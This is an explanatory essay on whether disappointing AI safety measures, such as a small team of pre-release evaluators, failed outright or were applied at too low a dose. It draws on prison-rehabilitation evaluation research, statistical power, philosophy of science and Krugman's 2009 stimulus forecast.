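# Did an AI safety measure fail, or was there too little of it?

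## What it means to say a safety measure was too small

AI safety measures are the steps that companies and governments take to keep AI systems from causing harm. In red-teaming, for example, testers try to make a system behave harmfully so that its makers can find and fix the flaws. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a developer takes on legal duties. Companies and regulators also hire staff to oversee AI systems and act on problems. When a measure disappoints, its defenders often reply that the idea was sound but showed no effect because people applied too little of it. This reply is the insufficient-dose defence. It is sometimes true, but defenders of a useless measure can also repeat it after every failure. Researchers who evaluate social programmes have argued about this defence since the 1970s, and much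 of the vocabulary comes from them.

### A team of ten

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and logs 40 serious incidents in a year. It then hires ten evaluators to test each new version before release and report flaws to the engineers. The next year it logs 41 incidents, and the team's director asks for a hundred evaluators.

The dose is how much of a measure people apply, in stated units. Here it is ten people or, at 1,600 working hours a year each, 16,000 hours. The delivered dose is how much of it reached its target. If the posts stood empty for half the year on average, and the evaluators then spent half their time on reports and meetings, the assistant got 4,000 hours of testing. The team may have added less testing than that. Michael Weiss, Bloom and Brock (2014) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Sources of Variation in Program Effects* that a programme can change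 outcomes only through the difference between what people receive with it and what they would have received anyway. They call this difference the treatment contrast. If engineers used to do 2,500 hours of testing themselves and stopped when the team arrived, the assistant gained 1,500 hours, less than a tenth of what the company paid for.

The rise from 40 incidents to 41 doesn't settle much either. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure, here the number of incidents in the same year with no team. Nobody can observe it, so the director has to use a baseline, which is a forecast or estimate of the counterfactual. Last year's 40 is a good baseline only if nothing else changed. If use of the assistant doubled, and incidents grow in step with use, the baseline should be 80, and the team has roughly halved the harm. If the underlying model became better behaved for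 other reasons, the baseline might be 30, and the team appears to have increased the harm.

The company has a null result when compared with a baseline of 40 incidents a year, meaning that it did not detect an effect, which is different from showing that there was none. If incidents happen independently, chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 40 up or down by about six (the square root of 40). A team that prevented four incidents a year could therefore easily have a year like this one.

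In asking for a hundred evaluators, the director is making an assumption about the dose-response curve, which describes how the effect changes as the dose rises. Wittmann and Klumb (2006), in *How to fool yourself with experiments in testing theories in psychological research*, list five shapes that the evaluation researcher Mark Lipsey distinguished. One is a step, with no effect below a certain dose and the full effect above it. Two others are curves on which the effect occurs mainly at strong doses or mainly at weak ones. The last two are a U and an inverted U. The director's request is justified only if there is a step somewhere between ten and a hundred evaluators, or if the curve rises late. But a line that stays flat at zero fits the result with ten evaluators just as well. So does an inverted U on which a hundred evaluators do worse than fifty because they overwhelm the engineers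 with trivial reports.

More data would help only if combined with identification, the reasoning and assumptions that let researchers infer a cause from data and not only a correlation. If the company has twenty products, it may well find the most incidents where it has the most evaluators, because managers send evaluators where they expect trouble. A natural experiment avoids this problem. It is an event outside the researcher's control that changes the dose for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a backlog in security checks might keep evaluators away from eight of the twenty products for six months. If the backlog had nothing to do with how risky those products were, the other twelve would make a fair comparison.

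### Five explanations, five decisions

At least five things could explain the 41 incidents. The first is that the testing may have no effect, however much of it the company does. Perhaps serious incidents arise when users connect the assistant to outside tools, in combinations that no test before release can reproduce. A hundred evaluators would then fail as ten did, and the company should spend the money on something else, such as monitoring the assistant in use.

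The safety measure may have been too small. Only this explanation supports the director's request, and even then it would be prudent to go to thirty first and, before that, to write down how many incidents should disappear if the explanation is right.

If the company never delivered the testing it announced, it shouldn't add ninety more posts yet. It left its existing posts empty for half the year, so it will struggle to fill a hundred, and meetings will take up the new testing hours as they did the old ones. It should fill the ten posts, protect their testing time and then reassess. People say "not enough" both when a company plans too little testing and when it doesn't deliver what it planned, so a management failure can lead to a request for more budget.

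The baseline may have been worse than expected, and without the team there might have been 60 incidents. Defenders of the 2009 US stimulus made a similar argument when unemployment rose above the official forecast. A worse baseline would be a reason to keep the team, though not by itself a reason to enlarge it. But anyone can raise a baseline after seeing the result, so the company should rebuild it from information that does not depend on the outcome, such as growth in use, or incident rates at similar products that had no evaluators.

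Finally, the company may have measured the outcome badly, because people find more incidents when they look harder. Suppose the team trained support staff to recognise incidents, and the share of incidents that reached the log rose from a half to two thirds. The 40 incidents logged in the earlier year would then represent 80 real ones, and the 41 logged in the later year would represent about 62. Harm would have fallen by nearly a quarter even though the number logged barely changed. Before changing the size of the team, the company should have someone recount both years under one definition, without knowing which year each case comes from.

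### Prisons and "nothing works"

Criminologists argued over these same explanations half a century ago. In 1966 a New York State committee that wanted to turn the state's prisons towards rehabilitation hired researchers, including the sociologist Robert Martinson, to find out which methods worked. They searched the English-language literature from 1945 to 1967 and kept 231 studies that had a control group and an independent measure of improvement. Martinson published the findings in 1974 as "What Works?", and *Prison Reform*, a White House staff memo (Ryan, 1975), summarised the article and attached its text. Martinson wrote that, with "few and isolated exceptions", rehabilitation efforts had made no appreciable difference to recidivism (the rate at which offenders return to crime), and readers shortened this to "nothing works".

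The article ends less firmly than that. Martinson thought the programmes might not yet be good enough, in which case prisons needed "a more full-hearted commitment to the strategy of treatment". Alternatively, education and therapy, even at their best, might be unable to overcome the tendency to reoffend. He also allowed that some programmes might be working and the research too poor to detect it. So the insufficient-dose defence was there from the start, alongside its main rivals, and he could not tell from the studies which explanation was right.

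At the Children's Village in Dobbs Ferry, New York, a researcher named Zivan tested an ambitious vocational programme with counselling, work assignments and help in finding a job after release. Recidivism did not change. But the institution's education staff were hostile to the programme throughout, and businesses would not hire the boys, so Martinson could not tell whether the programme was a bad idea or a good one that the boys never properly received. Glaser found that the prisoners who had attended prison school longest had also served longest, and were presumably the most likely to reoffend to begin with. Similarly, evaluators go to the riskiest products.

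Warren's study of young offenders on probation had a measurement problem that made the programme look more effective than it was. Youths whose officers had small caseloads had a lower failure rate than the controls. Martinson's group reanalysed the data and found that these youths had committed more offences, but their officers, who knew about the experiment, were slower to revoke probation. The experimenters replied that closer supervision had caught more of the offending. Martinson did not think this could fully explain the result, since the two groups of officers differed far more in leniency than in how often they detected offences.

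The main reply came from psychologists who thought the prisons had barely tried. Herbert Quay made the case against one admired study, and Lee Sechrest and Robin Redner generalised it in a chapter of the National Criminal Justice Reference Service's *How Well Does It Work?* (1979). They distinguished a treatment's strength, which is its planned intensity, from its integrity, which is how faithfully people carry out the plan. For an adult's urinary infection, eight tablets of the antibiotic tetracycline a day for six days is a strong treatment, and four a day is a weak one. A patient who is prescribed eight but skips half of them has had a strong treatment with poor integrity, because the delivered dose fell short of the planned one.

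Quay criticised Kassebaum, Ward and Wilner's study of group counselling, which had followed prisoners for 36 months and found no effect on parole. Martinson had praised its rigour. Sechrest and Redner examined the counselling the prisoners received. Most of the counsellors were prison officers with no professional training, and perhaps 40 per cent of them had little faith in the programme. Three quarters of the inmates agreed that men did not talk frankly in the sessions, and some groups had about fifty people. The researchers did not report how much time any individual spent in counselling.

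This is convincing as criticism of that study but weaker as a general defence of rehabilitation, because Sechrest and Redner called treatments feeble after learning that they had failed, and asked for "heroic efforts" without saying how heroic. They did better on job training, where they listed eight features of a strong programme, from training materials that match real workplaces to job placement after release. They conceded that if such a programme left recidivism unchanged, one might despair of job training, so they named a result that would defeat the defence. They also observed that strength can be assessed at any time, whereas integrity can be fully assessed only after treatment ends. A defender who thinks a plan is too weak should therefore say so before the results are known.

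The general verdict that "nothing works" did not last. Martinson softened it in 1979, and *Adult Correctional Treatment* (1998), a research review, concluded that treating adult offenders reduces recidivism and that behavioural and cognitive methods have larger effects on average than other kinds. The review supports rehabilitation, but the difference it found is between kinds of treatment, so it doesn't show that more 1960s counselling would have helped. The debate continues, and Logan, Wright and Meyers (2025) want evaluators to define success and failure before they start.

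### Theory failure and implementation failure

Edward Suchman, who wrote an early textbook on evaluation, described part of this problem in a diagram reproduced in *Evaluation Research* (Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland, 1976). In it, an activity sets off a causal process, which produces the desired effect. If the activity never sets off the process, Suchman called it programme failure, though later writers usually call it implementation failure. If the process runs but the effect does not follow, the theory has failed. Carol Weiss made the same distinction and urged evaluators to base their studies on an explicit theory of how a programme should work.

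This diagram shows the company which number it is missing, the count of serious flaws that engineers fixed because of testing. Testing should lead engineers to fix serious flaws, and fixing them should reduce incidents. If the team found only three serious flaws all year, testing had little chance to reduce incidents, and a larger or better-run team might find more. If engineers fixed two hundred serious flaws and the company still logged 41 incidents, those flaws probably don't cause the incidents, and more testing of the same sort would mostly lead to repairs that don't prevent them.

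Chatterjee and colleagues argued, however, that when a programme does not affect the causal process, this implementation failure is itself a reason to question the thinking behind the programme. In one of their cases, a Florida county set up a programme to coordinate services for patients returning from state mental hospitals. In a similar county with no coordinator, 91.7 per cent of patients received services from community agencies, and 81.3 per cent had their first contact within a month. In the county with the programme, the figures were 71.9 and 36.3 per cent. More of its patients also went back to hospital, 46.9 per cent against 38.5. Chatterjee and colleagues took these results as support for theories that trace mental illness to social conditions. The results give little support to those theories, because patients in the programme got less care than the others and nobody tested what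 more care would do. It is also unknown whether a coordinating office twice the size would have delivered more care or less.

In *Method and Theory in Program Evaluation*, Huey-Tsyh Chen objected to what he called black-box evaluations, which compare what goes into a programme with what comes out and ignore everything between. When such an evaluation finds that a programme failed, the evaluator cannot tell whether the theory was wrong, the implementation faulty, the treatment too weak or the measurement too insensitive. Chen's list lacks only the mistaken baseline, probably because the experiments he discusses use a control group to estimate what would have happened without the programme. A company that tests all its models, or a country that passes one law, has no control group.

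The sociologist Peter Rossi gave a reason to start out sceptical. According to Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, his "iron law" is that the expected effect of any large social programme is zero, and his "stainless steel law" is that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find zero. A review of ten randomised trials of large federal programmes found weak or no positive effects in nine. Rossi accepted that poor implementation of good ideas could produce this pattern, and a common statistical practice helps explain how. Wittmann and Klumb note that analysts usually code every treated person as 1 and every control as 0, as though all the treated had received the same dose. If many received little, the measured effect shrinks. But a diluted effect can be hard to tell apart from no effect at all.

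Poor delivery cannot be the whole explanation either. Vital City lists recent programmes that had null results even though their managers took great care over implementation, including the South Carolina expansion of Nurse Family Partnership, which often appears on lists of "evidence-based" programmes. An average near zero can also hide real differences between sites. Weiss and colleagues cite randomised trials in 59 US welfare offices, where the effect on participants' earnings over two years ranged from a loss of $1,412 to a gain of $4,217. Other things equal, offices that gave clients personal attention did much better than average, a difference in how staff worked that counting staff would not reveal.

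### What counts as a dose

Sechrest and Redner admitted that their comparison with medicine fails in one respect. A doctor knows roughly what a strong dose of tetracycline is, because most patients respond alike and standard treatments are well researched, but nobody could say what a strong dose of group counselling was for a man convicted of his first robbery. AI safety measures present the same difficulty, and each has several components that can vary separately.

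A red-teaming effort can have too few hours, too little skill or too little access. Two companies can both report 1,000 hours even if one paid novices to type requests into the public product and the other gave experienced testers a version without its safety filters and permission to retrain it. If the novices find nothing, someone who blames too few hours would run a quite different second test from someone who blames too little access. Skill may even determine whether extra hours help. In a parole experiment that Martinson reviewed, Johnson rated the agents who supervised young offenders. Good agents got better results whether their caseloads were large or small, but young offenders supervised by poor agents were more likely to fail when caseloads were smaller. More hours from weak testers might well have a similar effect, by giving engineers more false alarms to investigate.

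A law that regulates AI models above a compute threshold can be too small in two separate ways. Its threshold can be too high, so that it covers too few models, or the duties it imposes can be too light. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP covers more models, but if the only duty is to file a notice, the main result is more notices. A law that requires outside testing of three models may well be stronger than one that requires a form for each of thirty. The complaint that developers ignored the law is different from both, because it concerns how much of the measure was actually applied, as smuggling does for export controls on chips.

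The size of a staffing measure depends on headcount, authority and time per case. A regulator that grows from 50 reviewers to 100 while its workload grows from 100 systems to 400 has halved the time it can give to each. The nearest thing to a test again comes from parole. Over ten years, California's Special Intensive Parole Unit varied caseloads from 90 parolees per agent down to 15 across its projects. Three of the four phases produced no lasting or significant improvement. In the other phase smaller caseloads did help, but mainly in the north of the state, where agents returned violators to prison at relatively high rates. Martinson attributed the improvement to the threat of prison. Sechrest and Redner granted that caseloads could hardly go lower, but they doubted that contact between agent and parolee had risen in proportion. The projects therefore seriously tested smaller caseloads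 but left open what more contact would have done. The northern results suggest that extra staff achieve little unless they can act on what they find and are willing to do so.

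## When the claim can be tested and when it cannot

The dispute over the company's ten evaluators fits into one equation:

outcome = baseline − f(dose)

Here the outcome is the number of incidents, and the dose-response curve f gives the number that a team of a given size prevents. The company logged 41 incidents with ten evaluators, so 41 = baseline − f(10), which is one equation with two unknowns. If the director believes that ten evaluators prevent 20 incidents a year, he or she has to assume a baseline of 61, while a critic who thinks they prevent none has to assume 41. Neither can test the other's belief until the company estimates the baseline from separate information. Even then, the company learns only about f(10), and the director's request for a hundred evaluators depends on f(100).

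### Four dose-response curves

Suppose the company has a reliable baseline of 40 incidents a year and enough data to conclude that ten evaluators prevent at most one of them. The number that 100 evaluators could prevent depends on the shape of f. In the table, d is the number of evaluators and the other letters are constants.

| Shape | Formula for f(d) | Most that a hundred evaluators could prevent |
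|---|---|---|
| Linear | kd | 10 |
| Saturating | Md/(d + 10) | about 2 |
| Threshold | 0 below T evaluators, M from T upwards | all 40 |
| Rising then falling | ad − bd² | 10, and probably fewer |

On the linear curve, every evaluator prevents the same number of incidents, so if ten evaluators prevent at most one incident, a hundred prevent at most ten. The director may still be right that a bigger team would help, but can't promise to remove more than a quarter of the incidents. A more precise study that again found no effect would lower that limit.

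The director's case is weaker under the saturating curve. M is the most that testing could prevent, and with these numbers ten evaluators already prevent half of that. Testing may well follow this curve, because evaluators tend to find the obvious flaws first. If it does, finding no effect from a small amount of testing implies that a large amount would also do little.

On the threshold curve, the company learns almost nothing from finding no effect at ten evaluators, because either testing is useless or T is more than ten. If a hundred also fail, T may be more than a hundred. This is the only one of the four shapes on which no low-dose null result, however precise, can rule out the insufficient-dose defence, though a smooth curve that stays nearly flat before it climbs comes close. Thresholds do exist. For example, guards on seven of a building's eight doors may stop no burglar who is willing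 to walk round to the eighth. But someone who makes this argument about guards can count the doors, and a director who makes it about evaluators should be able to identify what they must cover before testing has an effect.

If the curve rises and then falls, the dose may have been too large, a possibility that defenders rarely raise. If f(d) = 2d − 0.2d², five evaluators prevent five incidents and ten prevent none, so a company with ten should try a smaller team. Economists have a similar dispute about government spending, where the output gained per dollar may depend on the programme's size.

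### How a null result should change one's mind

Someone who doesn't know how a measure's effect depends on its dose can assign a probability to each possibility and calculate how a null result should change those probabilities. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.3 that the measure has no effect at any dose, 0.5 that its effect is proportional to the dose, and 0.2 that it works only above some threshold. A study at a low dose then detects no effect.

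If the measure does nothing at that dose, either because it is useless or because the dose is below a threshold, a study with the usual 5 per cent rate of false alarms will report a null result 95 per cent of the time. If the effect is proportional to the dose, suppose the study has a 60 per cent chance of detecting it, and so a 40 per cent chance of reporting a null. Bayes's rule multiplies the starting probability of each explanation (the prior) by the chance of a null under that explanation, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

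| View | Prior | Chance of a null | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect at any dose | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.42 |
| Effect in proportion to dose | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.30 |
| Effect only above a threshold | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.28 |

The proportional view becomes less likely, and the other two become more likely but stay in their starting ratio of three to two. A second null of the same kind would raise the threshold view to 0.34, and further nulls would move it towards a limit of 0.40. A defender can therefore correctly say that repeated failure has made a threshold more likely, but it has also made uselessness more likely, and no number of studies at this dose will change the ratio between them.

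A higher dose can separate the two explanations, which is the principle behind medical trials that raise the dose in steps. Suppose the company multiplies the dose by ten, in a study that would catch a real effect 95 per cent of the time, and again finds no effect. If the defender had said that the threshold lay below the new dose, the probability of that view falls from 0.28 to 0.03. If the defender had said only that the threshold was as likely to be above the new dose as below it, the probability falls only to 0.25. The vaguer defender also has less to gain, because a success would have raised the probability of the first view to 0.47 but the second to only 0.32.

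### Seventy-five years of data

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power can be very low for rare incidents, so the 60 per cent in that example is generous.

Take a country with an average of 20 serious AI incidents a year and a law that cuts them by 10 per cent, to 18. If incidents occur independently, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. To have 80 per cent power in a test at the 5 per cent level, researchers need this many years of data on each side of the change:

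(1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 + 18) / (20 − 18)² ≈ 75

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The test would require nothing else about AI to change for 150 years, and it would take even longer if incidents cluster because one flaw causes several. With one year of data on each side of the law, the power is about 6 per cent. A null result would then occur 94 per cent of the time if the law works and 95 per cent of the time if it doesn't, so it should barely change anyone's view of whether the law works.

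The best statistical argument for trying a larger dose is that larger effects take less time to detect. The number of years needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a law that cut incidents by 30 per cent would need about seven years on each side. If the effect is proportional to the dose, tripling the dose would prevent more incidents and make the effect much easier to detect. Researchers can also shorten the test by counting more common events. With 2,000 near misses a year in place of 20 serious incidents, nine months on each side would be enough to detect a 10 per cent cut, provided that the law reduces near misses and serious incidents alike.

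A confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is more useful than the word "null" alone. For the company that went from 40 incidents to 41, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 17 fewer incidents to 19 more. That range is too wide to support the conclusion that testing failed or that it nearly worked.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first name the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Suppose the country has ten years of data from before the law and ten from after, and both periods average 20 incidents a year. The standard test uses a 90 per cent interval, which here extends about 3.3 incidents a year either side of zero. If the law must prevent at least five incidents a year to be worth keeping, the government can conclude that it isn't worth keeping at its present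 strength. If preventing two would be enough, the government needs at least 27 years of data from each period to reach that conclusion, even if the averages are equal.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2004) states the general principle that a test gives good evidence that an error is absent only if it would very probably have detected the error had it been there. Critics who declare a measure useless after one quiet year break this rule as badly as the measure's defenders do. Even a successful equivalence test at a low dose covers only that dose. Researchers need the shape of the dose-response curve to say anything about a larger one.

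### Which assumption to blame

*Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) quotes the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who wrote in the early twentieth century that a physicist can never test a single hypothesis, "but only a whole group of hypotheses". When the prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The company's hope of fewer incidents rested on several assumptions, including that the baseline was correct and the log accurate, and the 41 incidents count against the whole set. The director gives up only the assumption that ten evaluators were enough.

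W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people change their other beliefs drastically enough. They can plead hallucination or even revise the laws of logic. Duhem's claim was weaker than Quine's, which seems to let the director refuse ever to concede. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that although Duhem thought nobody could conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis, it doesn't follow that one can always save it by adjusting something else. According to an editor's summary that accompanies a reprint of Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the philosopher Larry Laudan held that the thesis of Quine and his followers is either true but innocuous or dramatic and false. The director may fairly say that 41 incidents do not refute testing, but Duhem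 doesn't support the claim that no number of incidents ever could.

Quine did not think that all adjustments were equally sensible. People prefer to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible, and this usually stops them from holding on to a claim against strong evidence. Someone who denies that there are brick houses on Elm Street, to use Quine's example, soon has to explain away the photographs and the residents. A dose claim about a single programme is much easier to defend, because the director can move the required number of evaluators from ten to a hundred without changing any other belief. The company can make the claim harder to defend by connecting it to other facts. If ten evaluators are far too few for this assistant, they are presumably too few for similar assistants, and the director would have to explain a competitor that halved its incidents with a team of eight.

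It also helps to check the other assumptions separately. Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagined that the radio observatory at Jodrell Bank found planets circling a distant star in positions that contradicted the best theory of gravity. Astronomers could give up either the theory of gravity or the theory of radio-optics they had used to work out the positions. They could not tell from the contradiction alone which theory to give up, and if they treated one as settled, the other would seem to be refuted. A company makes a similar choice when it treats its incident log as settled and questions its evaluators instead. Auditing the log takes little work and would help the company find out whether it was right to trust the log.

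### Good and bad rescues

In Vienna in 1919, Karl Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately attributed it to inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper later concluded, in the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), that Adler's theory fitted every possible case. It could explain both a man who tries to drown a child and a man who dies trying to save one. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend by a specific amount near the sun, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that prediction to be wrong.

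Safety directors can fall into Adler's habit of treating every outcome as support for their view. They may argue that their team deserves more people when incidents fall, because it is succeeding, and needs more people when incidents rise, because it is overstretched. Popper compared this kind of reasoning to that of astrologers, whose predictions are so vague that they can hardly be wrong. "Not enough" is vague in the same way until someone attaches a number to it.

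Popper accepted that a determined defender can rescue any theory. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), he listed four ways to do it: add a new assumption to save the theory, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist. The company can use all four. Its director can say that ten were too few, narrow the meaning of "serious incident", question the people who keep the log, or suggest that whoever designed the programme never understood it.

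Popper's rule was that a new assumption must make the theory easier to refute. "Ten evaluators were too few" breaks this rule, because the director's position now rules out less. "Ten were too few, and thirty will cut incidents by a quarter within two years" follows it, because it adds a prediction that can be tested. Popper's example of an assumption that broke the rule came from physics. Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and FitzGerald and Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide it. Popper wrote that this proposal had no testable consequences. He later conceded that it had some, though fewer than relativity, so the distinction is a matter of degree. He also allowed people to blame a single unrepeatable observation on error. If the incident log was offline for a week in March,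 the director can reasonably say so.

Scientists hold on to theories longer than Popper recommended, and sometimes they are right to. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. As Worrall recounts, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet. They calculated where another planet had to be, and astronomers found Neptune there. Leverrier later tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and proposed a planet close to the sun called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and found nothing, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without another planet. Both attempts to rescue Newton's theory were respectable because Leverrier said where the new planet should be, so astronomers could check.

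Lakatos built his account of science on cases like these. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he described a research programme as a hard core of central ideas with a protective belt of adjustable assumptions around it. In a progressive programme, adjustments to the belt lead scientists to predict facts nobody expected, and some of the predictions come true. In a degenerating programme, supporters make the adjustments afterwards to explain failures. His main example was Marxism, whose followers explained the rising living standards of workers, the revolution in backward Russia and the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague, always after the event.

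By this standard, the director should be able to name something the company has not yet looked at. If the team is too small, evaluators should still be finding serious new flaws at a steady rate when their time runs out. If almost everything they found came in the first half of their 4,000 hours, more of the same testing would probably add little. The company may already have the records to check this without hiring anyone.

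Lakatos was also more patient than Popper. He argued that new programmes may need decades before they produce anything, and that nobody should abandon one until there is something better. The advice to wait for something better suits budget decisions, since a company can't spend the same money on both evaluators and monitoring. The advice to wait decades is harder to follow, because a physicist who spends thirty years on a mistaken theory mostly loses time, while a company that relies on a useless safeguard for that long exposes its users to harm throughout.

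### Claims made before the result and after it

Popper insisted that anyone who wants a test to support their claim must say beforehand which results would refute it. It isn't obvious why the timing should matter, since a claim like "ten evaluators are too few" is as true or false before the results as after them.

Mayo explains this by severity in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have found any flaws the claim had. A claim can be probable and still be "terribly tested" by the data. In the Bayesian example, the threshold view reached a probability of 0.34 after two null results, but neither study could have counted much against it. A director who first mentions a threshold in December is in the same position, having chosen the explanation because it fits the results.

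Many Bayesians reject this. They hold that once the data are in, all that matters is how probable each hypothesis makes those data, not what else the test might have found. Mayo (2025) still disputes this view, and agrees with her critics that much of the long disagreement between the two schools of statistics is about this question. For dose claims, it makes less practical difference than one might expect. A Bayesian would also notice that the director had several excuses to choose from in December, and would want to know how probable this one seemed in January, for which a dated memo is good evidence.

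An early claim can be worthless too. Some people say that every programme is too small, which gives them an excuse if it fails and does them no harm if it succeeds. A useful warning has to be one that results could contradict. A director who writes in January that ten evaluators will make no noticeable difference will look wrong if incidents halve. The warning should also state how much of the measure would be enough, what effect that amount should have, and by what date.

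A claim made in December has not yet been tested, but the director can make it testable by writing it down as a prediction for the next year. Companies should allow this once. If thirty evaluators also fail and the director then says that a hundred were needed all along, the company has reason to doubt the director's predictions, whatever it has learned about testing.

### "More Dakka"

The strongest case for the insufficient-dose defence is that people often do stop too soon. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *More Dakka* (2017) gives four examples. The Bank of Japan printed some money to revive the economy, which helped a little, and then stopped. Doctors treated winter depression with bright lamps, which helped a little, but did not try much brighter ones. A drug improved one patient's blood marker in proportion to the dose, and patients whose marker reached a healthy level recovered fully, but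 Mowshowitz could find no report of anyone raising the dose that far. Mowshowitz himself once sent a letter of gratitude, felt better, and never wrote another.

Mowshowitz's explanation is that people treat the standard amount of something as the thing itself. A doctor who has prescribed the usual lamp has "treated" the patient and won't be blamed if it doesn't work, but could be blamed for trying an unusual dose. This is plausible for AI safety. A company that has done some red-teaming can truthfully say that it red-teams its models, and doing more would not change that statement. Mowshowitz writes that if something is a good idea, "you need a reason to not try doing ...".

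In all four of these cases, the small dose had already helped. "The more you do, the better it works," as he puts it, so the benefit was still rising with the dose. The company's ten evaluators have shown no such benefit. The defence therefore needs the bolder argument Sarah Constantin makes in *More Dakka in Medicine*, that medical researchers often conclude a treatment doesn't work when a much higher dose would have worked. Chemotherapy failed against cancer until doctors combined several drugs, raised the dose to a level that would otherwise have killed the patient, and controlled the side effects with another drug and with breaks between doses. If they had tried only a safe daily dose of one drug, they would have concluded that chemotherapy was useless.

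This shows that a null result at a low dose can be badly misleading. It doesn't show how often, because treatments that fail at every dose rarely become famous. The doctors also changed the drugs and the schedule along with the dose, so chemotherapy is partly an example of doing something different. David Manheim, who supports Mowshowitz's approach, warns in *A Dozen Ways to Get More Dakka* (2024) that people should first check whether they are doing the right thing. For example, getting better at mathematics won't help someone who keeps failing job interviews for another reason.

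Mateusz Bagiński gives the main reply in *Don't Overdose Locally Beneficial Changes* (2026). His example is that a very overweight person should eat less, but should not live on 100 calories a day. Each increase in a dose changes the situation in which the next one acts, so a benefit at one level doesn't guarantee a benefit at the next, and he recommends going "incrementally and carefully". One reader objected that people stop short much more often than they overshoot, but even if that is true, a company can't tell from it which mistake it has made. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post gave an example of overshooting. Shops sell melatonin, a sleep aid, in doses already too high to have the proper effect, and people who find that it doesn't work take more.

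Mowshowitz's stopping rule is to raise the dose until it solves the problem or starts to cause other problems. This is sensible for a measure that has begun to help, but a useless and harmless measure never meets either condition, so only the expense can stop the increases. The rule also relies on the person who sets the dose to care about the harm. Mowshowitz wrote that no country had printed too much money because it wanted more inflation, but another commenter pointed out that some governments have done just that, because inflation did them less political damage than higher taxes or default would have. Similarly, a safety director whose department grows with each increase may not be the best judge of when to stop.

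Even a sincere director can end up asking for larger and larger teams. Suppose there are five equally likely possibilities: testing starts to work at 20 evaluators, at 40, at 80 or at 160, or it never works. Suppose also that the company can always tell whether it is working. At the start, a team of 20 has a 20 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the chance is 25 per cent for 40 evaluators, then 33 per cent for 80 and 50 per cent for 160 if each team before them fails. Each new team has a better chance than the last one had, even though by the time the director asks for 160 evaluators, the chance that testing works at any of these sizes has fallen from 80 per cent to 50 and the team costs eight times as much as the first. If the team of 160 fails, this director has to conclude that testing never works, because the list ends there. But a director who is free to add 320 to the list afterwards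 can go on asking for as long as the company will pay.

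## The 2009 US stimulus and forecasts made before the result

The best-documented dispute over whether a measure failed or was too small concerns the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which Congress passed in February 2009 to pull the United States out of a deep recession. The act cost about $800 billion, split roughly equally between tax cuts, benefits such as unemployment pay and Medicaid (public health insurance for the poor), and grants, contracts and loans. In January, two of President-elect Obama's economic advisers, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, had forecast that unemployment would peak near 9 per cent without a plan and at about 8 per cent with one. Even with the act, unemployment reached about 10 per cent, higher than they had forecast without a plan.

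Critics concluded that stimulus doesn't work. National Affairs' *Crisis Economics*, for example, compared the promised 8 per cent unemployment with the actual rate. Supporters replied that the plan had been too small. People usually say this after a disappointing result, but the economist Paul Krugman had argued it, with numbers, six weeks before the Act became law.

### Krugman's calculation

Krugman (2009), in *Stimulus arithmetic (wonkish but important)*, a blog post of 6 January, started from Okun's law, a rule of thumb that GDP has to be 2 to 3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been to cut unemployment by one percentage point. Krugman used 2 per cent, the figure more favourable to the plan. American GDP was roughly $15 trillion, so cutting unemployment by one point would take $300 billion a year in extra output.

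According to press reports, the plan would cost $775 billion over two years, or about $150 billion in tax cuts and $240 billion in spending each year. For the fiscal multiplier on spending, the extra output per dollar of stimulus, Krugman used 1.5, an estimate by Mark Zandi of the forecasting firm Economy.com. For tax cuts he assumed a multiplier of 1, which he considered generous because businesses would get about half the cuts and would probably do little with them.

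150 × 1 + 240 × 1.5 = $510 billion a year

510 / 300 = 1.7 percentage points

If unemployment would have averaged 9 per cent over two years without the plan, the plan would bring it down to 7.3 per cent. Krugman put full employment at about 5 per cent unemployment. He gave no figure for the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at full employment, but his numbers imply one. Unemployment would have been four points too high, and at $300 billion a point, the gap would have been $1.2 trillion a year. The plan would have filled a little over 40 per cent of it. Filling all of it with the same mix of measures would have taken about $1.8 trillion over two years. If Okun's law requires 3 per cent of GDP per point of unemployment instead of 2, the plan would have lowered unemployment by 1.1 points instead of 1.7.

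Krugman finished by predicting that unemployment would peak at about 9 per cent and fall slowly, and that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, would say that government spending doesn't work. The New Republic's *Flashback* later called the passage "eerily prescient" and noted that his only error was the unemployment rate, which went above 10 per cent.

### What the early date shows

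Krugman's explanation that the stimulus was "too small" can't have been an excuse for the result, because he gave it before there was one. In the same post he also forecast a specific effect, 1.7 points, and a director who says "not enough" in December usually doesn't offer a figure like that.

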